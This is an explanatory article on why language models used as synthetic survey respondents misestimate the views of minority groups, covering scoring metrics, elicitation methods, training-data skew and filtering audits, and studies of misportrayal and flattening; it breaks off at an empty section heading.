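# Why language models misestimate the views of minority groups, and how to validate their estimates group by group

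## Asking a language model what a group thinks

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have put survey questions to these models instead of to people. They describe a person or group, ask the question, and treat the output as an estimate of what real members of that group would answer, a practice called perspective estimation. A synthetic respondent is a model instance whose answers stand in for those of a person or type of person. Perspective estimation is cheap and fast, but a model may estimate some groups' views much better than others'. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from surveys of adults in the United States and may not apply to other countries.

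### The task and how to score it

The task needs a question with fixed answer options, a group, a model, and a human survey to check the model against. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked members of its survey panel how much they worry about paying their bills. Among all adults, 34% answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Those shares, written (0.34, 0.40, 0.26), are the population's response distribution. For adults earning $100,000 or more, the distribution was (0.12, 0.43, 0.45). A good model, asked about these high earners, would return three shares close to those. Naming only the group's most common answer, "not at all", would miss the 55% who chose something else.

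Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, use this example to explain total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to make two response distributions equal. The formula takes the gap between the two distributions on each option, adds the gaps up and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

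For high earners against the whole population, the gaps are 0.22, 0.03 and 0.19. The distance is half their sum, or 0.22. This means that 22 in every 100 high earners would have to change their answer to "a lot" to match the population, 19 of them from "not at all" and 3 from "a little". The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. To score a model, a researcher calculates the distance between the model's estimate for a group and the group's real answers.

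Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with a question to which everyone answers "a great deal". A model that puts everyone at "a fair amount" gets the same distance as one that puts everyone at "not at all", although the first is much nearer the truth. For ordered options, the researchers prefer the 1-Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers must move. In the bills example, 19 people in 100 move two steps and 3 move one, or 0.41 steps per person. Dividing by the longest possible move (two steps) and subtracting the result from 1 gives an agreement score of about 0.80.

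### Persona prompts

A persona prompt tells the model which identity or profile to answer as. Santurkar and colleagues tried three short formats. One shows the model an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, one gives a brief self-description in free text, and one tells the model to pretend to be a member of the group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) reports that personas range from a single demographic attribute to the transcript of a two-hour interview, and that it is still an open question whether more detail always makes the answers more valid.

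Prompts also differ in the role they assign. Some ask the model to speak as the person, while others ask for an outside prediction, as when Rennard and Xypolopoulos cast the model as an expert demographic researcher. A prompt can also include real data. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave models the group's actual answers to the five most similar questions, which is possible only where someone has already surveyed the group.

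### Three ways to get a distribution

The most literal method is to sample many synthetic respondents. The researcher asks the model for one answer per persona and counts the answers, much as a pollster would. This takes many runs, and using fewer makes the estimates noisy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos drew 100 personas per group but had each answer only a tenth of the questions, so each estimate rested on about ten answers. They warn against judging accuracy from numbers that small. Repeated runs can also produce too little variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a test on travel destinations, not opinions. Asking a model for one choice at a time gave degenerate distributions, while asking once for the whole distribution gave a much richer one.

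A second method is to read the model's answer probabilities. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. If the options are labeled A, B and C, the researcher can look up the probabilities of those letters and rescale them to add up to 1. This takes only one run, but many companies restrict access to these probabilities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejects requests for them and that Anthropic's interface does not provide them.

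The researcher can also ask the model what share of the group would choose each answer. The model might write "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 55%", or divide 1,000 hypothetical respondents among the options. This works with any model, but *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) notes that the stated shares can depend on how the request is phrased, and that there is little theoretical reason to treat them as true probabilities. Some researchers combine this method with personas. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each persona states a set of shares and the researchers average them.

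The method used to get estimates from a model greatly affects their accuracy. Meister and colleagues compared methods on US opinion questions, cross-national questions and a new set of questions about which books people would read. With GPT-4, the average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.229 when the model stated the shares and 0.550 when they read its answer probabilities. Guessing equal shares for every option scored 0.363, which is better than the answer probabilities. Having the model write out 30 sampled answers scored 0.278, though even 30 draws from the true distribution would score 0.115. Another experiment suggests that the method caused part of the error, not only the model's lack of knowledge about people. When they told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip, the answer probabilities did not match that bias, while the stated shares came much closer.

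Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Survey Response Generation*, with eight methods, ten openly downloadable models and 32 million simulated answers to US and German political surveys. They advise against using answer probabilities, and they found that averaging the shares stated for each simulated person matched subgroups (parts of the population defined by one or more attributes) well across all four surveys. The advantage over the most common way of reading answer probabilities varied a lot. Stated shares cut the distance by about 0.22 on vote choice in Germany's 2017 election and 0.30 in its 2025 election, but the difference on the 2016 US presidential vote was not statistically significant.

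### The original case for synthetic respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues launched this line of research with *Out of One, Many* (2022). They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases, each tied to a different kind of person, and that the right description in the prompt could select among them. Most critics at the time treated bias as a single slant that ran through a whole model. The paper introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model's patterns of ideas, attitudes and social context mirror those of real subgroups.

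They also proposed "silicon sampling" to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. In their notation, V is a vote and B is a backstory, meaning a person's demographic profile. A model's overall forecast combines P(V|B), how each type of person votes, with P(B), how common each type is in the training text. Silicon sampling replaces P(B) with backstories from a representative survey, which corrects the mix of people but leaves P(V|B) as the model learned it. They say the method works as long as the model gets P(V|B) right. That is in doubt for a group that the training text covers badly.

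"Out of One, Many" tested whether GPT-3 could simulate how survey respondents voted. The study used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to write first-person backstories for respondents, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." It then measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's 2012 vote share at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. It put Donald Trump's share at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. Scored as Republican or Democratic, the simulated votes matched the respondents' real votes 85% to 89% of the time.

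The results by group need more careful interpretation. The backstories included party and ideology, which predict most votes. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, compared with 74% for weak partisans in 2012 and 2016. It was 94% to 97% for Black respondents, but Black voters chose the Democrat by very large margins in all three elections, so a model could score well by giving nearly everyone the same answer. In 2012, the correlation between simulated and real votes, a stricter test, was 0.71 for Black respondents and 0.90 for the whole sample. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it was only 0.02 in 2020.

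Two other studies supported the case. In one, people read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, and judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. In the other, an interview-style test with twelve survey items, the strength of the links between answers was also close to the human pattern. The researchers did not expect the model to reproduce individuals, confined their evidence to US politics, and recommended silicon samples for exploring hypotheses before paying for a human survey. Later work has made even that use look less reliable. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated the interview test under different set-ups to see whether the match with humans would change. Ahnert and colleagues cite that work as showing that simulated answers can vary widely with the model and the wording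 of the input.

### Whose views the default answers resemble

Santurkar and colleagues asked instead whose opinions a model gives when nobody tells it whom to represent. They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, the standing survey panel behind the bills example, and compared nine models, all now several generations old, with 60 US demographic groups. On the agreement scale described above, all 60 groups were closer to the overall US public than any of the models was.

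The models also matched some groups' views better than others', and which groups they matched best depended on post-training, the stage after next-word prediction that makes a model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Models without it tended to agree most with people who were moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's post-trained models agreed more with liberal, educated and high-income people. The gaps were modest. OpenAI's davinci, which had no post-training, scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. The related post-trained model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.692 and 0.708, so it was slightly closer to the high earners but agreed less with both groups than davinci did. One reason for its lower scores is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Santurkar and colleagues used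 answer probabilities, which Meister and colleagues later showed can understate a model's knowledge, so the low scores partly reflect the method.

Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little. On 500 contentious questions, it moved most models closer to the group's views, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the differences in how well the models matched each group remained. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

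### Two senses of "minority"

Those groups are not all small. Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2025) counts 1,813 people aged 65 or over among 5,022 respondents. But Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the workers whose ratings OpenAI had reported using to train its assistant models were that old.

"Minority" can mean that a group is rare in the population, or that it is marginalized, with less power and less say in how others describe it. Often a group is both, as Black Americans are, but it can be only one. People with a postgraduate degree made up just 975 of the 5,022 respondents but are not marginalized, while women made up 2,758 and have long held less political and economic power than men. The distinction matters because rarity leaves researchers with few human answers to check a model against, whereas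 marginalization affects who writes the text that a model learns from, and can do so even for a large group.

### Sampling error and the noise floor

A survey reaches only some members of a group, so a second survey would reach different people and get a slightly different result. Pollsters express this sampling error as a margin of error, usually set so that about 95 in 100 surveys would land within the margin of the true figure. In Pew's 2025 reference survey, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for all 5,022 adults, 6.0 points for the 512 Black adults and 8.9 points for the 211 Asian adults. If half of those Asian respondents favored a policy, the true share could plausibly be from 41% to 59%. The margin does not cover every source of error. For example, Pew's Asian sample represents only English speakers, and surveying more of them would not fix that.

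The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. By that rule, Pew would need roughly 5,100 Black respondents, ten times as many as it had, to match its precision for the public as a whole. Pollsters therefore recruit extra members of small groups. Pew recruited extra Hispanic adults for its panel in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2025).

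Sampling error also limits how well anyone can grade a model. The noise floor is the distance expected between two human samples of the same group from sampling alone. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured it by splitting each group's respondents into two random halves and comparing them. The average distance was 0.079 for groups defined by one attribute, such as Hispanic adults, 0.120 for two attributes and 0.147 for three. A miss of 0.15 is therefore well above the floor for a typical one-attribute group but about equal to it for a typical three-attribute group. Unless misses are compared with the floor, small groups will look badly simulated even if the model simulates every group equally well. The floor overstates the sampling error in a comparison between a model and the full group, because each half contains fewer people. A perfect model compared with the full group would typically miss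 by only about half these amounts.

### Why thin data make the method attractive, and who uses it

Synthetic respondents are most appealing for groups with little human data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that one round of a large US panel contains about thirty Black Republicans, while a model can supply a thousand synthetic ones cheaply. But a larger synthetic sample reduces only the randomness in the model's own output. If the model is wrong about the group, the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Checking the model against the thirty real respondents would reveal only a very large error, because their margin of error is at least 18 points.

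People use it anyway. Several companies sell access to synthetic populations, according to Kutzner and colleagues, and social scientists use them to pilot studies, test experimental designs and replace participants who are hard to recruit. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, add cases where asking people has its own drawbacks, such as rating disturbing content or testing a secret product. In consumer research, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method developed with Colgate-Palmolive that came close to human rankings of purchase intent across 57 product surveys. In politics, Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, reports on simulated focus groups for campaigns, and Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, examined whether synthetic respondents could mimic real ones in polling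 for the 2026 US midterms.

Some of these uses need more accuracy than others. A confusing question found in a pilot is easy to fix, but a forecast of how a community will respond to a policy may decide whether anyone consults that community at all. Kutzner and colleagues complain that people often cite evidence from the first kind of use to justify the second. Pew, whose surveys supply much of the human data in this field, does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). When Pew tested synthetic surveys, they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Black adults and Republicans (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

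## How skewed training text can distort a group's estimated views

One possible reason for errors like those Pew found is the text a model learns from. If that text contains little from a group, the model has less information for estimating the group's opinions. This explanation holds only if the text is skewed, the skew makes the model worse at predicting the group, and that weakness carries over to survey answers. The evidence is much stronger for the first condition than for the last.

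### What representation bias is

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) defines representation bias as occurring when a model's data contain too few examples of some part of the population it will serve, causing the model to perform worse for that part. Even a perfectly random sample can lead to this bias. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the sample will contain few of its members, and the model will probably be less reliable for them. A marginalized group may be further underrepresented because of how people collect text.

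Other problems are also called bias. Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" for cases where the data are accurate but the world they record is unjust. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched reality. Similarly, a model's estimate that few members of a group trust the police can be correct even if past mistreatment explains the distrust. "Measurement bias" arises when the data contain a poor stand-in for the attribute of interest, such as arrests in place of crimes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the same three categories.

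The categories matter because they call for different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a program that scores female job candidates too low. He also adds more women to his data, but this doesn't help because the program learned from human ratings that were unfair to women. Similarly, more text about a group will improve estimates of its opinions only if the text reflects what the group's members think.

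Representation bias also differs from representational harm, which occurs when a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype, as when a search engine shows more advertisements about criminal records to people who search for African American names. Such harm can occur even when data about the group are plentiful. Representation bias is also distinct from a model's default opinions. A model could sound liberal by default and still estimate conservatives' answers well when asked for them.

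### Two ways to measure it

*Representation Bias in Data*, a survey by Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), describes two standard measures of representation. The representation rate is the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the largest. Coverage is the number of examples from a group, which the researcher compares with a chosen minimum. If women are the smaller group in a dataset of 1,000 people, a representation rate of 0.8 requires at least 445 women, while a coverage minimum of 100 requires only 100. One rule of thumb sets the minimum at 20 to 50 examples for each minority subgroup, but it comes from work on tables of data, not text.

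A group can have a low representation rate but high coverage. Suppose a collection holds 990 texts from a majority and 10 from a minority. The representation rate is about 0.01 and the minority's coverage is 10. If the collection becomes 100 times larger with the same mix, the rate doesn't change but coverage rises to 1,000. Language models learn from billions of documents, so a group with a tiny share of the text can still account for millions of documents.

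Web text is also hard to count by group, because few documents include information about their authors. Researchers instead count proxies, such as uses of a dialect or mentions of well-known people. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), which tested GPT-4 on questions from the World Values Survey, used each language's share of the world's websites.

### Why training can neglect small groups

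A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the text it is learning from. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over all the text as low as possible. If we sort the text into groups, the average is a weighted sum:

total loss = Σ (group's share of the text × group's loss)

If one group supplies 1% of the text, a very large improvement on its text lowers the average loss over all the text no more than a barely noticeable improvement on everyone else's. Cutting the loss on the group's text by 1.0 lowers the average by 0.01 (0.01 × 1.0). Cutting the loss on everyone else's text by about 0.0101 lowers it by about the same amount (0.99 × 0.0101).

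Each step of training adjusts a model in a direction that combines the directions that would help each group, again weighted by the group's share of the data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for software that scores science tests in California. High-scoring answers from students still learning English made up less than 1% of the data. The researchers argue that the software therefore learned what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent speakers, and marked these students down for valid answers in less familiar English.

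This weighting alone does not show that today's very large language models must do badly on small groups. The weights make a model trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other only if it cannot fit both well. A large enough model could learn one pattern for the majority and another for the minority, and the total loss is lowest when both groups' losses are as low as possible, whatever the weights. A group's small share of the training text would then slow learning about that group without preventing it.

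### How error depends on the number of examples

Having only a few examples also leaves a group's views uncertain, even for a model with unlimited capacity. If only 20 texts show what members of a group think of a policy, and 12 are favorable, the group's true level of support could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, even if the texts are a random sample. A model could fit all 20 texts perfectly and still badly misestimate the group's support.

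Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error falls as data accumulate:

error for group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the error that shrinks only with more examples from the group, and the second is the error that shrinks with more examples from anyone. The last term, δ, is the error that more data cannot remove. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink, and σ and τ set how large they are. If σ is zero, group membership makes no difference to the prediction, and other people's data are as useful as the group's own.

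Both terms are needed when, for example, the same characteristics predict an outcome in the same way for two groups, but one group's outcomes are always higher by a fixed amount. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared relationship, but estimating the fixed difference requires data from that group itself. Similarly, a language model might learn from everyone's writing how views on taxes relate to views on welfare, but it would need text from a particular community to learn that the community is unusually supportive of both.

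Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets of images, book reviews, and records of people. For pictures of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5, so four times as many examples from a group would roughly halve the first term. For the book reviews, the only text dataset, p was below 0.1 for both genres and q was close to 0.4, so reviews of one genre helped considerably in predicting ratings of the other. The researchers warn against taking the individual estimates too literally, because quite different values can fit the same data. But the result suggests that a small group's share of the text may matter less when its members write much like other people.

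The formula also assumes that groups do not overlap and that each has some minimum number of examples. It accounts for the total amount of data from other groups, but not for how similar those groups are. The theoretical results require the same exponents for every group, which the fitted values did not always support, and none of the five tests involved a large language model. Most importantly for opinion estimates, the formula assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the group, but outsiders write much of the text about some minorities.

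Under those assumptions, Rolf and colleagues show that overrepresenting small groups can reduce the average error, not just the error for those groups. If two groups are equally hard to learn about and p is 0.5, the best training set for a population with a 1% minority would draw about 4.5% of its examples from that minority. The first few examples from a small group reduce its error so much that the average falls, even though the group makes up little of that average. Giving extra weight to existing examples is less effective. It helped most when a group's share was very small, but it had little effect on two of the datasets and made predictions worse on the book reviews.

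A shortage of data does not always cause harm. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs were trained to tell whether a point in a picture lay inside the outline of a cat. When the researchers removed the training points around one ear, the programs missed 54% of the cat's points in that area, compared with less than 5% overall, because they drew a smooth line where the ear should have been. Removing points from a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4%. If opinions work the same way, the groups most at risk of being misestimated are those whose views differ from what a model would predict from similar groups, not simply those with the least text.

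### Where the text goes missing

Some people's views are lost before anyone builds a dataset, because people choose whether to write online. Shahbazi and colleagues illustrate this self-selection with a mail survey that asks whether people like answering surveys. If 10% reply and nearly all of them say yes, the survey provides little information about the other 90%. Most large open text collections are also predominantly English. *Bias in Large Language Models*, a review by Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), notes that the software that splits text into pieces for a model tends to split rarer words into more pieces. The same content can therefore take many more pieces in one language than in another, and names and terms from minority languages may reach the model in fragments.

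Developers then decide which text to keep, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes several common methods. OpenWebText, a popular collection, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times, so its contents depend on Reddit users' tastes. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to discard pages that differed too much from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of books. Other developers delete text that contains words from a blocklist or that a classifier rates as toxic.

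The most detailed recent audit, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, 0.18% in its relatively lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text. Small shares can still amount to many documents. The 0.12% found in the Dolma collection came to about 3.1 million.

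Filtering explains part of the shortage of African American Language in training text. The word blocklist for C4, a widely used collection, cut the number of documents in African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, but shrank the whole collection by only about 8%. A 2021 audit of C4 had already reported a similar imbalance. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American Language than the English that the researchers associate with white Americans. Most of the filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are available online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

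These figures are rough. The researchers found the documents with a classifier built for Twitter posts, and when native speakers checked samples from C4, they saw features of the dialect in fewer than half. The audit shows that the dialect is scarce in the training text, but it doesn't show that the views of Black Americans are scarce, because many Black Americans write in mainstream English and their opinions can enter the text that way.

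Stranisci and Hardmeier looked instead at who appears in the text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, identified the people named in them, and sorted them by gender and by whether their origin was Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes ethnic minorities such as African Americans. Women received about 21% of the mentions before any filtering. The researchers then applied seven filters, three of which appear below.

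| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed text about women at nearly twice the rate of text about men, partly because it targets sexual words. Among Western women, the harm filters removed text about pornographic actors most often. The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more, so filtering does not always disadvantage the less powerful group. In this test, the blocklist's effect was also small compared with the imbalance already in the text. The method counts only people with entries in Wikipedia's databases, so it measures who is written about, not who writes.

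Researchers cannot repeat these audits on most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers now disclose less about filtering than they used to. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content in reports including those on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

### Caste and religion in stories about India

A model trained on skewed text could reproduce the skew or exaggerate it. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, examined this outside the usual US setting. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers used the resulting stories to study caste. They used the other half of the stories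 to study religion.

For each combination of ritual and state, the researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged variety. In one version, they made the same request 100 times, and the model had no memory of earlier stories. In the other two, they showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. They coded every story by hand and compared the results with India's 2011 census. They sorted castes into the government's categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, and "General", the socially dominant castes outside the other three.

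With the plain prompt, the General castes were heavily overrepresented. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for variety had inconsistent effects. In Rajasthan and Odisha, it sometimes pushed the General castes below their real share, while in Uttar Pradesh they were still overrepresented by up to 43 points in birth stories. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual. Asking for variety changed this only in Odisha, where it mostly produced more stories about tribal customs and few about Muslims.

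Seth and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the skew in its training text, turning a small advantage for the dominant group into near-total dominance. They reason that there is plenty of digital text by and about Muslims in India, so a lack of data cannot explain why Muslims almost never appear in the model's stories. Their evidence does not establish amplification, which Wang and colleagues define as the gap between groups in a model's output minus the gap in its training data. The gap in the training data is unknown because OpenAI has not released the data. Seth and colleagues show that the stories are much more skewed than India's population, but online English text about Indian weddings could be just as skewed as the stories.

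Seth and colleagues suggest that the model amplifies the skew by favoring whatever is statistically most likely, but the sampling setting they used would not have this effect. At that setting, the model draws words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so a group with 14% of the probability should appear in about 14% of the stories. If the model does amplify the skew, its probabilities must be more skewed than the training text. Post-training could cause this, as it seems to have done for the older OpenAI model that put more than 99% of its probability on a single survey answer.

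The study tested one model, now several generations old, and only in English. It also did not cover opinions. A model that rarely writes about a Muslim family unprompted might still estimate Muslims' survey answers well when asked to. The findings apply most directly when researchers let a model invent its own synthetic respondents, because most of them may come from the dominant group.

### Does more text lead to better estimates?

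Most evidence connecting training text to opinion estimates comes from comparisons between countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models answer World Values Survey questions for 2,420 demographic subgroups in 59 countries. The models were more accurate for people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also found smaller errors in countries with more internet users and higher income per person. Depending on the model, however, internet use explained only 8% to 24% of the variation between countries, and income 11% to 27%.

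Internet use and income don't directly measure the amount of training text. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and their citizens' views may be closer to the answers that models give by default. In that case, a model would estimate those views more accurately even if it had learned no more about the people who hold them. The comparison between countries may also not apply to minorities within one country, since Black and white Americans share a language and many of the same websites, while people in Nigeria and Norway mostly do not.

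Jian and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence from an intervention. Further training on text in a particular language made models more accurate for the groups that speak it, as one would expect if a shortage of text were part of the problem. The gains were uneven, though, and adding text in a language does not necessarily add text written by a minority.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 85 small models trained on the same web text with different amounts of computing power. More computing power steadily improved their predictions of World Values Survey answers. The researchers combined this with results from 35 larger models and concluded that opinion estimates will improve quickly for populations that English web text represents well, and more slowly for those it represents poorly. Gains on general benchmarks also predicted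 gains for the underrepresented populations less reliably. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly linking a group's representation in training text to the accuracy of its estimated views, but it mainly concerns how fast estimates improve, not how accurate they are for a given amount of text.

Language models may misestimate minorities' views because there is too little text about these groups. This explanation is plausible but mostly inferred. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text by or about one group, then compare their estimates with the group's real survey answers. The 85 models that Ziems and colleagues evaluated can't be used for this test because they all learned from the same collection of text.

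## Descriptions by outsiders and lost variety within a group

A model can misestimate a group's views even when it has plenty of text about the group, if outsiders wrote most of that text. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that ordinary training leads to two errors when a persona prompt names an identity. Misportrayal occurs when a model's answer for a group resembles what outsiders say about the group more than what its members say. Flattening occurs when the simulated members of a group vary too little.

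### Why outsiders' descriptions might dominate

The argument that models misportray groups starts from the fact that writers rarely mention which groups they belong to. A blind woman who posts about taxes seldom mentions that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her post what blind people think of taxes. Text that does mention blindness may come from blind people, but also from sighted relatives, doctors and journalists. A prompt to answer as a blind person uses the same label, so the answer is likely to draw on text where that label appears. If outsiders wrote much of this text and describe blind people differently from how blind people describe themselves, the answer will lean toward the outsiders' view.

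Both conditions may hold for some groups but not others. Wang and colleagues checked whether outsiders who imitate a group answer differently from its members. The difference was often not statistically significant, though it was clearer for Black people and Black women. They did not measure who writes the text that mentions each group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that quality filters shift training text away from members' perspectives and toward those of misinformed outsiders. The filter audits described earlier support this only in part, because they measured dialect and who appears in the text, not whose opinions it contains.

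### Why variety might shrink

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is lower when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. They argue that this loss rewards the most likely output and discourages a range of answers.

The argument does not work as stated, because cross-entropy loss penalizes a model for exaggerating the majority view. Suppose 60% of the texts by a group's members support a policy and 40% oppose it. A model that predicts 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.98. A model that learned its training text perfectly would therefore reproduce all the variety in it.

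Variety could still shrink for other reasons. The text may be less varied than the people, for instance if articles about non-binary people repeatedly discuss pronouns. Post-training is another likely cause, because it often rewards the answers people prefer rather than answers that match how often each view occurs. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared Ministral 3 models before and after post-training on estimates of how groups would judge online comments. Post-training cut the variance of the estimates by about a factor of ten and generally increased their bias. If post-training is the main cause, flattening is not an inevitable result of learning from web text, and a different kind of post-training might reduce it.

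### The test with 3,200 people

To test both claims, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The study covered 16 identities: Black, White and Asian people; men, women and non-binary people; Black and White men and women; three generations; and people with attention deficit disorder, with impaired vision or with no disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They told the models to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per question.

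All nine questions required free-text answers. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked about politics, and the researchers picked topics on which survey answers differed most between the identities, such as immigration and gun regulation for the gender groups. Three were judgment tasks, in which the racial groups explained whether a message was toxic and the gender groups rephrased complaints positively. The researchers used the last three questions only to compare different prompts.

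The researchers first removed phrases that stated the identity, such as "as a woman". They then used six measures of whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. Two compared wording, two compared meaning, and two compared ratings of the answers on a five-point scale. For example, one measure of meaning found the member's answer and the outsider's imitation most similar to each model answer, then compared the two distances. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

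On the question about living with the identity, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, the counts were 32 of 48 for non-binary people, 27 of 48 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 of 48 for women and 15 of 48 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The judgment tasks, including toxicity labeling, showed no such effect because naming an identity barely changed the answers.

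A shortage of text cannot explain the result for White people. White Americans are neither rare nor marginalized, and they write a great deal. But they seldom mention their race, which many treat as the norm, so people of other races may write much of the text that explicitly discusses being White. Other people also publicly discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision a great deal. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that misportrayal depends on who talks about a group. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. If they are right, researchers cannot predict which groups a model will misportray from how marginalized those groups are or how much their members write.

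The 24 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same answers, and they show only which set of human answers was closer, not by how much. Some of the resemblance may also come from the task. A sighted person imitating a blind person and a model given the same instruction both have little more than a label to go on, so both may focus on blindness regardless of who wrote the model's training text. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) cites a related finding that, in risky decisions, models matched what people expected others to do better than what people actually did.

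Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers judged that 6 of the 100 people imitating non-binary people had done so, compared with 2 of the 100 non-binary participants. The same was true of 8 of the 100 people imitating women and none of the women. The team could not reliably filter out these answers and left them in, which would make the outsiders look slightly more like the models.

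### How much variety the models lost

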